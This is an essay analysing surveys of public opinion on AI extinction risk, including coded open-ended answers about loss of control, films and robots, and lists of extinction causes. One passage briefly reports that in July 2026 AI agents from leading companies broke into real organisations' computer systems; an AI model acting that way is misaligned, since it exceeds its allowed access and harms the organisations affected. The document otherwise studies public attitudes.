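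A few answers under the same theme cite regulation instead. One person disagreed because they thought AI would not be a problem "as long as AI is handled correctly from the get-go". That is more or less what the signatories were asking for, so this person seems to have agreed with the purpose of the statement they rejected.

Some of the roughly 80 people who denied that AI would cause extinction had another danger in mind. One knew that the signatories feared a rogue system, but thought governments using AI on their own people were a much greater threat. Another saw AI as a tool that people could use for harm, but not for physical harm or extinction. Both would probably support some restrictions on AI, yet the poll groups them with people who think there is nothing to worry about. Others wrote only that they didn't believe the claim, so we can't tell which danger they were rejecting.

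People who work on AI safety often answer the objections about control, emotions, bodies and films. Those four themes account for at most 59 of the 342 people, or 17%. Many more people said that something else mattered more.

### What the people who agreed had in mind

The study's main limitation is that the researchers coded only the explanations of people who disagreed, which leaves out 759 of the 1,101 respondents. They found the explanations of those who agreed less informative because many only repeated that AI was a risk, such as one saying that AI "has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously". People who neither agreed nor disagreed mostly wrote that they weren't sure or didn't know enough. We therefore learn very little from the study about what the 59% who agreed pictured, although that is the figure people usually quote.

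People who agreed gave vague answers partly because agreement is harder to explain than disagreement. Someone who rejects a statement normally objects to a particular part of it, while someone who accepts it can just repeat it. But the vague answers might also mean that some people had no picture of extinction in mind. People who had a clear picture but didn't feel like typing would write similar answers. The researchers could have told these groups apart by asking respondents how they thought extinction might happen. They warn that people may not know their real reasons and may make up an explanation afterwards. This applies to those who agreed as much as to those who disagreed.

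*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) asked students whether they agreed that AI extinction risk should be a global priority and, in a separate optional question, what concerned them most about generative AI. The researchers dropped 53 of the 326 respondents for failing an attention check, and around 40% of the remaining 273 agreed with the statement. Of the written concerns, which the researchers sorted by hand, 44 were about job loss, 17 about relying on AI too much, 16 about misinformation, 13 about misuse and nine about extinction.

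So even if all nine of those students agreed with the statement, about 100 others agreed without naming extinction as a main concern. Some will have skipped the optional question, and a student can want governments to prevent extinction but worry more about finding a job. One of the nine expected AI systems to take over the world, either because a human directed them to or by their own "volition", an answer that covers both misuse and a misaligned agent.

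Dupont got very different answers by asking why AI at least as intelligent as a human would be safe or dangerous. People were far more likely to write about the dangers of greater intelligence than about unemployment or fairness. They mentioned machines smart enough to take over, the *Terminator* films, and people turning AI into a weapon. Dupont calls these answers unprompted, but the question had asked people to imagine a machine as clever as they are, so it's not surprising that many wrote about being outsmarted. The Harvard students, who were asked only about generative AI, wrote mostly about jobs. The people who agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement had read the word "extinction" but nothing about what kind of AI might cause it, so we can't infer what they pictured from either set of answers.

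Some people who accept the statement may be expressing a general worry about AI without having thought much about extinction. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 2,800 American adults to rate several positions on AI. People who agreed more strongly that AI poses a significant danger also tended to agree more that we should concentrate on problems such as bias instead of speculative harms, even though the second position plays down the first. The researchers suspect that both ratings reflect a broad concern about AI. However, this survey used different wording from the extinction statement and had no written answers to check this explanation against.

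Agreement is much higher among people who have gone out of their way to hear about the danger. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard based on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, agreement with the statement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Most of them had already read or heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments, so they probably understood the statement roughly as intended. But they had also chosen to attend the talk, and only about six of them hadn't agreed beforehand, so the survey couldn't show whether explaining the danger persuades people who disagree.

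When Rethink Priorities published its first AI poll of 2023, run in April, it worried that such questions might produce "pseudo-opinions" and announced a project using qualitative methods to find out how people thought about them. The study of the 342 may have been part of that project, but its researchers still listed interviews and focus groups as future work. No interview results seem to have appeared since. The researchers also said in 2023 that they might later analyze what the people who agreed wrote, but that analysis does not seem to have appeared either.

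## Pew's open question on AI risk, and what people mean by losing control

Pew Research Center sorted the written reasons of people who are worried about AI, which Rethink Priorities did not do. However, Pew asked about AI's risks to society in general and didn't mention extinction. The answers show what people think of when they consider AI risky, which may not be what they picture when a pollster asks about human extinction.

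Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults on 9–15 June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen home addresses, whereas YouGov's members sign up themselves. But many people refuse or drop out, and Pew puts the cumulative response rate at 3%. Asked to rate the risks of AI "for society as a whole", 57% of respondents chose high (32%) or very high (25%). Another 26% chose medium, 6% low or very low, and 11% weren't sure.

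Pew then took a random half of the sample and asked those who had answered "high" or "very high" for their main reason. These 1,515 people typed answers of any length, or told an interviewer if they were taking the survey by telephone. Pew Research Center (2025) lists all the categories in the results published alongside the report. As in Rethink Priorities' study, one answer could count under several categories. Multiplying each category's share by 0.57 gives the rough share of all adults.

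| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Of those asked | Of all adults | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 15% | Dependence, laziness or thinking less (22%), harm to education and art (4%), making us less human (3%), loss of social connection (2%), harm to creativity (1%) |
| Information becomes less accurate | 18% | 10% | Hard to tell what is real (11%), misinformation (6%), AI's mistakes (3%) |
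| Human control of AI | 17% | 10% | AI taking over (9%), no control over AI (8%) |
| People use AI for bad purposes | 11% | 6% | Scams and hacking, for example |
| Job loss | 9% | 5% | |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | 5% | AI is unproven (6%), companies (2%), data (1%) |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | 3% | Privacy and security (3%), safety (2%) |
| Environment, inequality, "unknown interaction with AI" | 2% each | 1% each | |
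| General dislike of AI | 1% | 1% | |
| Other | 6% | 3% | |
| Unclear | 4% | 2% | |
| No answer | 16% | 9% | |

It would be easy to misquote the 17% for control as the share of Americans who worry about losing control of AI. It is a share of the people who had already rated the risks as high. Among all adults,

$$0.57 \times 0.17 \approx 0.10,$$

so about one in ten both rated the risks as high and gave control as a main reason. Even this isn't the share who worry about control. Pew didn't ask for reasons from people who rated the risks as medium, and some of them may worry about it too. Someone who feared both scams and a machine takeover may also have written only about scams, because Pew wanted the main reason. For groups of this size, Pew's margin of error is about three points, so the order of the second and third categories means nothing.

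None of Pew's categories covers extinction. Anyone who wrote about AI wiping out humanity presumably ended up under "AI taking over" or "Other". Two weeks later, YouGov found that 43% of adult citizens were concerned about AI ending the human race. Suppose, very generously, that everyone who gave Pew a reason to do with control or misuse, left the box blank, or gave an answer that Pew filed under "Unclear" or "Other" was thinking of extinction. They would make up at most 54% of those asked, or about 31% of all adults. That would still leave about 12% of adults who were concerned about extinction when YouGov named it but either didn't rate AI's risks as high or gave Pew a different reason. The true share must be much larger than 12%, since most people who write about scams aren't thinking about extinction.

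### What respondents had just read

The reasons people gave were less spontaneous than they look, because Pew Research Center (2025) asked several other questions about AI before the one about risks. Respondents had already said how important it was to be able to tell whether AI had made a picture, a video or a piece of text, how much control they had over whether AI is used in their lives, and whether they wanted more. Immediately before the questions on risks and benefits, they had rated their concern that AI would worsen people's ability to do things on their own.

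The three most common reasons match these topics closely. People wrote that AI makes us dependent, that it is getting hard to tell what is real, and that humans may not control it. None of the earlier questions about AI mentioned crime or jobs, which ranked lower among the reasons. Tourangeau and Rasinski's experiment with the Monetary Control Bill showed that a block of earlier questions can affect an answer in this way. But Pew probably chose its topics because people were already worried about them, and it didn't vary their order, so we can't tell how much the earlier questions affected the answers.

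Pew also asked people who rated AI's benefits as low for their main reason. Only 7% of these 421 people mentioned control, although they had answered the same earlier questions about it, so those questions can't explain the whole 17%. Asking about risks seems to bring control to mind more than asking about benefits does.

### Four kinds of control

Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, the report chapter that covers the written answers, gives one example of an answer about control. A man in his sixties wrote that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI". He expected the technology to move faster than the plans, policies and laws meant to soften the upheaval it would cause. His complaint was about how slowly governments work, and he did not mention an AI that resists people.

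"AI taking over" sounds closer to a misaligned agent, but AI can take over jobs or schoolwork as well as the world. Under the erosion of human abilities, Pew quotes a schoolteacher who wrote that AI is "slowly taking over from us" traits such as curiosity and critical thinking. Pew's coders evidently used the rest of her answer to classify it. If she had written only "AI is taking over", they could not have told which kind of takeover she meant.

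Other surveys help separate the meanings of "losing control". Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in Germany to rate a statement about AI that humans can't control. Another example is an interview in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), which covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

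| What the lack of control consists of | A question or answer that uses it |
|---|---|
| Laws come too slowly | Pew's respondent in his sixties, who expected technology to outrun regulation |
| Companies answer to nobody | Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher, who told the Los Angeles Times that the government would let companies "do whatever they want" |
| People have no say over AI in their own lives | Pew's question about how much control people have in whether AI is used in their life |
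| Nobody can stop the machines | The German statement that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans" |

Only the last of these is what experts mean by loss of control. The meanings are connected, though, because slow laws and unaccountable companies could be why nobody can stop a dangerous system later. The man in his sixties may have had this in mind when he wrote about upheaval, or he may just as easily have been thinking of mass unemployment.

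Control over AI in one's own life has the least to do with catastrophe, but questions about it get some of the largest percentages. In June 2025, 57% of Americans told Pew that they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives. The same share rated AI's risks as high, but this is a coincidence. 61% wanted more control, up from 55% in August 2024. A person might give these answers because her phone has an AI feature she can't switch off, or because her bank has replaced its telephone staff with a chatbot.

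The people who felt powerless in this sense don't appear to be the ones who feared extinction, because the two follow opposite patterns by age. Kennedy and colleagues found that 74% of people aged 65 and over felt they had little or no control, against 42% of adults under 30. In YouGov's 2023 poll, under-30s were twice as likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Older people may simply find it harder to avoid or adjust the AI in the services they use. In any case, "six in ten Americans want more control over AI" is not evidence that they fear an AI takeover.

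Complaints about companies are also hard to classify. Pew had a separate category for distrust of technology companies, which 2% of those asked mentioned. An answer like "nobody is keeping these companies under control" could go there, under "no control over AI", or both. Pew published its category labels but not the rules for applying them, so readers can't tell which answers about companies count towards the 17%.

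### Uncontrollable but not deadly

Brauner and colleagues asked directly about AI that humans can't control, and separately about the destruction of humanity. They recruited 1,100 people in Germany through an online panel and asked each to rate 15 statements drawn at random from a list of 71, so about 230 people rated each statement. Each statement completed a sentence beginning "In 10 years, AI", and respondents rated it on six-point scales, including one from "will not happen" to "will happen" and one from low risk to high risk. The researchers converted the averages to a scale from −100 to +100.

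| In 10 years, AI... | Will it happen? | How risky? |
|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 |
| destroys many jobs | +46 | +49 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +34 | +53 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18 | +57 |
| considers humans as a threat | −12 | +39 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 |

These figures are average ratings, so +18 does not mean 18% of Germans expect AI to escape human control. On a six-point scale converted in this way, the two middle answers are worth −20 and +20, so respondents leaned slightly, on average, towards thinking humans would lose control of AI within ten years, and slightly towards thinking AI would not destroy humanity.

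The German results are the best evidence in these surveys that people can expect to lose control of AI without expecting it to kill them. Respondents also thought it unlikely that AI would see humans as a threat, so for many of them "can no longer be controlled" can't have meant a hostile machine. They may have pictured software that has spread too far for anyone to withdraw, or decisions that nobody can appeal. If a poll had reported only the control statement, readers would have thought that Germans half expected an AI takeover.

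Respondents rated an AI that destroys humanity as less risky than one that humans can't control, and less risky than one that supervises their private lives (+67), though it's hard to see how destroying humanity could do less harm. They may have rated it lower because they didn't expect it to happen, in which case the "risk" answers would mix likelihood with harm as much as YouGov's "concerned" answers do. However, the researchers found no significant link between the 71 statements' average ratings for likelihood and risk. They acknowledge that they know little about why people gave these ratings, because they didn't ask.

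Brauner and colleagues also had respondents choose the most important aim for governing AI from a list. Human control and supervision was the most common choice, at 45%, compared with 13% for transparency. This time "control" meant people overseeing how others develop and use AI. Someone could choose it because they wanted a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis, without having thought of a machine that prevents people from switching it off.

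### Job loss at 9% and at 64%

In Pew's survey, 9% of those asked for a reason mentioned job loss. Anthropic (2026) found that 64% of Americans worried about it, more than about anything else. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, commissioned YouGov to conduct the survey, called the Anthropic Public Record, of 51,993 people aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025.

The two figures come from very different questions. Anthropic showed people a list of 20 possible harms, asked them to flag each one that concerned them personally, and then had them rate their worry on a five-point scale. It counted everyone who chose the second point, "somewhat worried", or higher. Pew's respondents had to think of job loss themselves, and to consider it a main reason for rating the risks to society as high. Anthropic's share is also of its whole sample, while Pew's 9% is only of people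 who thought the risks were high. As a share of all adults, Pew's figure falls to about 5%, which widens the gap with Anthropic's 64%.

Most people who worry about job loss don't mention it when Pew asks for their main reason. This is a little surprising, because so many Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Perhaps people don't think of unemployment as a "risk" in the way they think of losing the ability to reason or recognise the truth, or perhaps Pew's earlier questions had turned their thoughts elsewhere. The difference in format changed the order of people's worries as well as the size of the numbers. Job loss came first on Anthropic's list but only tied for fifth on Pew's.

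Fear of AI "going rogue" ranked last of the 20 harms, at 27%, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*, which describes it as a fear of AI destroying civilisation. Anthropic reports that people named criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often. The 27% includes people who were only somewhat worried, but it is still about five times the share of adults whose answers to Pew were filed under "AI taking over". This suggests that many people who wouldn't have raised the danger themselves said they worried about it when a survey named it.

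The 27% is also well below YouGov's results on extinction, which were 43% in June 2025 and 45% in the spring of 2026. If everyone concerned about AI ending the human race had pictured a rogue AI, the figures should be closer, since both surveys drew respondents from YouGov's panel. Some of those concerned about extinction probably had terrorists or governments in mind, or nothing definite. But the question formats could also explain much of the gap. People working through 20 harms can save effort by leaving boxes unticked, whereas YouGov's extinction question makes them choose an answer, and two of the main options count as concern. Anthropic also asked what concerned people personally, which may have steered them towards things they expected to affect their own lives.

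An extinction question names the outcome and leaves people to work out how it might happen. Neither a list of risks nor an open question about risks reproduces this. A list suggests worries that people would not have thought of, while an open question lets them write about whatever comes to mind first, which for most people is laziness or fake pictures and has nothing to do with extinction. For understanding answers to extinction questions, the most useful part of Pew's results is how few people mentioned a takeover unprompted, whether or not they pictured it as experts do.

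### After the break-ins of July 2026

In July 2026 the public learned that AI agents made by leading companies had broken into real organisations' computer systems. This gave anyone who had thought of uncontrollable AI as science fiction a reason to reconsider, and it might have changed what people mean when they say they are worried about AI.

Just before the news, on 22–28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults and found 52% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, little changed from 50% a year earlier. Pew offered fixed answers this time and didn't ask for reasons, so the figure is a baseline only for people's mood.

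Several pollsters have since asked about control or harm. In an Associated Press and NORC poll published in October, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times describes the danger of AI escaping human control as an increasingly pressing concern, but a single poll result can't show an increase. The question about human control would also attract support whatever people meant by control. Someone who wants stricter laws for AI companies, someone who wants a say over the AI in her workplace and someone who fears a machine takeover would all call it important.

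In the CBS News poll from September, most Americans worried that AI models would harm people on their own, but this isn't good evidence of a jump from Anthropic's 27% for rogue AI ten months earlier. Harming people covers much more than destroying civilisation, and an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers would count. Anthropic's survey also listed rogue AI among 19 other harms that people could flag or skip, which CBS News didn't do.

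People still seem to worry more about other people than about the machines. Anthropic found this before the break-ins, and Quinnipiac University Poll found it again in September. Control outranked misuse in Pew's written answers from 2025, 17% to 11%, but the 17% includes answers about having no control over AI. Without those, only the 9% for "AI taking over" remains, which is slightly below misuse. Some people who mentioned misinformation or fake pictures probably also had a human culprit in mind.

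None of these polls asked people to explain their answers in their own words, so there is no good evidence on whether their reasons have changed. Pew is in the best position to find out, because it could repeat its 2025 question with the same categories and see whether "AI taking over" still accounts for 9%. It would also have to keep the questions before it in the same order, since changing the questionnaire might change the answers.

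Until then there are only interviews like the one with Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, in the article on the October poll. He said his biggest concern was losing his job, and described a line of self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, where "the robots came back and killed everybody". Of the future of AI he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A coder could file his remarks under job loss, AI taking over and no control over AI, although he was talking about his own lack of control.

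## Which causes of human extinction people name, with and without a list

The polls described so far either told people that AI might end humanity or asked about AI without mentioning extinction. Pollsters can also ask about extinction and see whether people name AI as a cause. YouGov gives people a list of causes to choose from, while two other organisations have given them blank spaces to fill in. People don't have to react to a statement about AI killing everyone, so they are under less pressure to agree with it.

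### Robots on the list

From 14 to 16 August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three things they thought were "the most likely to cause human extinction". Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth with 16%, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. Fewer people picked a religious apocalypse (12%), the bees dying out (11%) or a solar flare (7%).

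Only 2% picked an alien invasion, although a quarter of Americans had told YouGov in 2023 that they were concerned about one. People can say they are concerned about any number of things, but here they could pick only three. AI also dropped, with 16% picking it after 43% had said they were concerned about it two months earlier. But the share who picked AI was still over a third of the share who had been concerned about it, compared with less than a tenth for aliens. So worry about AI seems to reflect more than a habit of ticking "somewhat concerned".

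The wording of the option can itself suggest what to picture. Someone who has never wondered how AI could end humanity might pick it because the word "robots" reminds them of a film. YouGov counts that answer together with one from someone who was thinking of software with no body. People who picture misuse may not choose this option at all. If they imagine terrorists using AI to design a virus, they could just as well pick "a pandemic", and if they imagine AI launching missiles, they could pick "nuclear war".

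### Three blank spaces

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise public awareness of threats to humanity's survival, has run open surveys asking people to list three events, in order of probability, that "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". The question doesn't mention AI, so that the surveys can measure how many people connect it with extinction unprompted. In the first round about 7% of Americans did. The Dutch figure was about 11%, as Elsey and Moss (2024) report in *British public perception of existential risks*. The American share has risen in every round since.

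| Round | Americans who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

The samples are small, with 350 people in April 2023 and about 300 in the later rounds, so the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be chance. The rise from 24% to 34% probably isn't, because the margin of error on the difference is about seven points. The Existential Risk Observatory's write-up of the second round gives the growth from 6.9% to 12.3% as 178%, but the correct figure is 78%. All participants came from Prolific, whose users tend to be more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and the write-ups don't describe any adjustment for this.

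The Existential Risk Observatory counts people as "aware" of the danger if any of the three causes of extinction they name is AI. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't. This rule is easy to apply, but it misclassifies some people as aware and others as unaware. Someone who answers "computers" might mean a software fault that sets off a nuclear war, while someone who answers "technology" may be thinking of AI. A person who knows the arguments about AI well but considers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more likely also counts as unaware.

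A reader raised this last objection under the write-up of the December 2025 survey. The Observatory replied that it probably made little difference, because most people find human extinction almost absurd and very few have three other serious worries about it. But people can name three causes without seriously worrying about them. When Elsey and Moss asked the British public for three causes, 1,302 of 1,452 people gave exactly three. Many of them had presumably never worried about an asteroid, and wrote it down because there was a space left.

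The Observatory also warns that some participants don't take all its questions seriously and some contradict themselves, so it doesn't consider the 24%, or later the 34%, very meaningful by itself. It has more confidence in the trend, which makes sense if people are careless in the same way in every round, but they may not be. Participants can now paste a survey question into a chatbot, and a chatbot asked for three causes of extinction might well include AI. If more people did this in 2026 than in 2022, the share naming AI would rise without anyone changing their mind, though there's no evidence on how many did.

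### The same question in Britain

Elsey and Moss ran their survey for Rethink Priorities between 31 July and 2 August 2024. The organisation could not fit an open question into its large regular survey because typed answers take too long and so cost too much. Instead, it paid Prolific users in Great Britain 30p each for a separate survey of about two minutes. Participants listed the three things they thought "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years". They learned the topic only after starting, which made people with a special interest in extinction less likely to sign up.

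The researchers had 1,452 respondents after removing people who lived in Northern Ireland, failed an attention check or typed nonsense. They weighted the results to match British adults on age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote in the 2024 election. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, sorted each answer into one of about twenty categories and then checked its own choices, and a person confirmed or corrected them. Sorting mistakes are unlikely in the AI category because it covers any mention of robots, AI or artificial intelligence, and those words are easy to spot.

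An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI as a cause of human extinction, just behind natural disasters (10%) and far behind the most common answers. Elsey and Moss compared their results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons picked up to three causes from a list.

| Cause | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 | Written down unprompted, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
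| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemic | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 20% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 17% | 9% |

Most shares are higher in the open format, partly because nearly everyone gave three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents seem mostly to have picked two. The share for nuclear weapons is lower, but many people wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately. War and weapons of mass destruction together came to 75%. AI is the only one of the five causes that clearly did worse when people had to think of causes themselves. If YouGov's respondents picked two causes on average, AI made up about one in twelve of their picks, compared with about one in thirty of the written answers.

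On YouGov's list, the bees dying out tied with AI at 17%. Elsey and Moss based their categories partly on people's answers and didn't include one for bees. People evidently pick some causes mainly because they are on the list, and AI may be one of those causes.

Elsey and Moss offer two explanations for AI's lower share without a list, which they call speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction but find the idea plausible when they see it. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a list would make it seem an acceptable answer. I find the second explanation less convincing, because nobody was watching people type their answers. However, some of the Americans in Rethink Priorities' earlier study did dismiss the danger from AI as science fiction, so the embarrassment may be real for some.

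American figures don't show the same pattern. Only 16% picked AI from YouGov's list in August 2025, while 24% wrote it down for the Existential Risk Observatory four months later. The Observatory's British share was also high, at 19%, according to *Polls and surveys*, a summary by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. That is about twice what Elsey and Moss found. The Observatory's smaller samples and wider definition, which includes "computers", may explain some of the difference. Its results and YouGov's aren't comparable enough to show how a list affects AI's share. To find out, a pollster would have to randomly give half of one sample the list and the other half blank spaces.

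### When there are only three places

Limiting people to three answers also affects comparisons between groups. Elsey and Moss were surprised that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, because the party's manifesto had not raised concerns about it. They suggest that Reform voters, who were much less likely to write "climate change", more often had one of their three answers left for something less obvious. They advise caution about the difference because they had no immediate explanation for it.

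YouGov's American poll shows something similar. 18% of Republicans picked AI, against 12% of Democrats, while 12% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats picked climate change. The limit of three picks can't fully explain this, because people who chose anything picked about 2.3 causes on average (the picks add up to 208%), so many could have added AI and didn't. The party gap on AI might also be partly chance, as the poll included only 286 Republicans and 406 Democrats. Age made a clearer difference, with 21% of adults under 30 picking AI and 11% of people aged 65 and over, which matches the age pattern in YouGov's concern question.

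A ranking also doesn't show how likely people think extinction is. Suppose a man considers extinction practically impossible but writes "robots" first because he has to write something, while a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will end humanity and that war, a pandemic and climate change are each slightly more likely to. The Existential Risk Observatory would count him as aware and her as unaware.

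### What comes to mind

An open question measures what comes to mind when people think about extinction. If Tourangeau and Rasinski are right, that depends a good deal on what people have recently heard or thought about. The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI caused the rise to 34%. Some of the people behind that increase may have become convinced of the danger, while others may just have had AI on their minds because it was in the news. The figure is still the best sign so far that more Americans have linked AI with extinction without prompting since the break-ins of July 2026.

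Most people do not seem to think first of extinction when AI comes up, either. In late 2023, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival, while half thought of everyday life, such as jobs and society.

People who don't name AI as a cause of human extinction may still find the danger credible when they hear about it. In April 2023, only 12% of the Existential Risk Observatory's participants named AI, but 46% of Americans told YouGov that month that they were concerned about it ending the human race. A list from which people can pick only three causes also misses some who want preparations for a danger. YouGov (2023) reports that 5% of Britons picked robots or AI in 2016, before a ten-point rise seen in 2023. But 27% already thought in 2016 that the government should be preparing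 for such dangers. The gap was even wider in later figures for bees, with 16% calling their disappearance a likely cause of extinction and 72% wanting preparations for it.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory divided 350 participants into seven groups of 50 and asked them to name three causes of human extinction before and after showing each group one news article or video about AI and extinction. In each group, between about 30% and 52% named AI for the first time or ranked it higher the second time. Two Fox News items had the smallest effect and an item from *The Economist* the largest. No group saw unrelated material for comparison, and participants who had just seen an item about AI could easily guess which answer the researchers hoped for when asked the same question again.

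The participants also rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after reading the article. Average concern rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the item. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but it seems a single article can change what many people write down while making them only slightly more worried. It would also leave them with whatever picture the journalist chose. The Observatory measured this immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how many would still have named AI a month later.

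Neither organisation has published what people wrote, so there are no descriptions of how AI would end humanity to analyse. The answers may contain few descriptions anyway, because the questions ask for causes and a person with three spaces to fill can just write "AI". Coding could also remove the detail from fuller answers. Elsey and Moss have a separate category for man-made pandemics, including bioterrorism, so a coder would have to decide whether "a virus made with AI" belonged there or under AI. The Existential Risk Observatory shares its data on request, and about 100 people in its latest survey named AI, so a researcher could at least count how many of them wrote "robots".

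## Robots and films in people's idea of AI

In June 2025, people told Pew in writing why they thought AI was risky. A "notable share" of their answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society. She said this on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and didn't give a percentage. Pew's published categories don't include films, so its coders presumably filed many of these answers under "AI taking over".

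A notable share may still be a small one. Pew put the question to 1,515 people who had already rated AI's risks as high, and if 5% of them had named one of the films, about 75 answers would have mentioned killer robots or murderous computers. In Rethink Priorities' study, 2.9% of those who rejected the statement on extinction called the danger science fiction. AI can remind two people of the same film, and one may find the danger frightening while the other finds it silly.

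Yam thinks that films prepared people to see AI as sinister decades before chatbots existed, and she couldn't remember a film about a sinister smartphone. In her view, people seem to worry about control, or about a machine that stops behaving as humans intended. If she is right, many of those who wrote "Terminator" meant something close to a misaligned agent. But this is her impression of the answers, and Pew hasn't published enough of them for others to check it.

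### What "AI" brings to mind

When researchers ask people to describe AI in their own words, few mention a robot from the *Terminator* films. Yet after ChatGPT became popular, a columnist claimed in The Independent's *The killer robots are coming!* that the phrase "artificial intelligence" almost certainly makes people of a certain age think of one.

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported on an online survey of 1,078 people in the UK. The survey asked everyone who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend, and 622 answered. A quarter mentioned robots, while 42% described computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions. Only 14 people, about 2%, mentioned fiction. Six of them named the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title repeats the words of the question, and two named *The Terminator*.

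Asking people to describe AI encourages them to define it, and someone who defines it as a computer that learns may still expect it to turn on people one day. Cave and colleagues also showed respondents the claim that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", without mentioning robots or films. Of the respondents, 44% had come across this idea in the media or in conversation, 45% were concerned about it and 30% thought it likely to come true. So in 2019 a large share of the British public knew the idea of machines overpowering people, though hardly any used a film to explain what AI was.

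*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports a July 2019 online survey that asked 10,005 people in eight countries, including the United States, Brazil, India and South Korea, what feelings or emotions AI brought to mind. Coders sorted the answers using 92 codes, which the researchers combined into four main groups. They put the code "Skynet or Terminator" in the "Futuristic" group, along with robots, aliens and any description of AI as advanced. They put "AI takes over" in the "Worrying" group, along with job loss and surveillance. Someone who wrote only "Skynet" would therefore be counted under "Futuristic" but not under "Worrying".

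Across the eight countries, 24.4% of answers were futuristic and 22.7% worrying. Both groups cover much more than films, so neither figure measures how many people thought of films. Respondents mentioned such ideas in different ways. One Australian hoped for something amazing but feared "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". Another wrote about machines taking over humans, added a smiley, and then praised face recognition "on a serious note". An American complained that nobody seemed to watch films or read science fiction, where AI always ends badly. Respondents also named films or TV shows as a source of what they had learned about AI (40%) almost as often as social media (45%).

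These two surveys took place before most people had used a chatbot. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ..." between May 2023 and August 2024, when ChatGPT was already well known. They recruited about 1,000 people a month on Prolific. Participants couldn't paste text into the box, and the researchers removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own. Software grouped the remaining 11,790 comparisons by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20 types.

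| What AI is like | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| A tool | 10% |
| A brain | 10% |
| A search engine | 9% |
| An assistant | 8% |
| A robot | 8% |
| A genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4% |
| A god | 1% |
| A thief | 0.5% |

Americans who compared AI to a robot were mostly not describing an enemy. The 8% for robots includes an answer that describes a humanoid robot "like the Terminator" and one that compares AI to a robot that tries to think but has no feelings, which is not much like a film villain. Cheng and colleagues used software to score how warm or cold the wording was, and the robot comparisons were warm on average, as was every other type except the thief.

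Comparisons to robots became more common over the 16 months, although people might be expected to stop thinking of robots once they had used a chatbot. Comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer. The share of Americans who compared AI to a robot is still much lower than the quarter of British respondents who mentioned robots, but Cave and colleagues counted any mention in a free description, whereas each American gave a single comparison. Cheng and colleagues also asked how AI works, which is a poor way to find out what people fear it might do.

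Some participants described the danger of AI without mentioning machines from films. Two compared it to a useful animal that could turn on its owners: one to a tame wolf, "really cool" but potentially dangerous, and the other to a dog that may suddenly bite.

Interviewers have more time to find out what lies behind people's survey answers. In October 2020, the FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, interviewed 25 Americans for about two hours each (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, 2021). The interviews covered technology in general and then the use of AI in policing, child welfare and health care. Participants thought of AI as new, impressive technology. Amazon's Alexa and Fitbit watches came to mind more readily than robots taking over, though people had that idea too. Hardly anyone brought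 up the surveillance societies of "Big Brother" or the film *Minority Report*, even when discussing AI that would help the police.

Conklin and colleagues also describe how people reached the idea of an AI takeover. People assumed that AI keeps improving, reasoned that it would eventually surpass human abilities, and concluded that it would replace humans or even rule them. Films may have suggested that conclusion, but the reasoning behind it is a simple version of an argument that many experts make.

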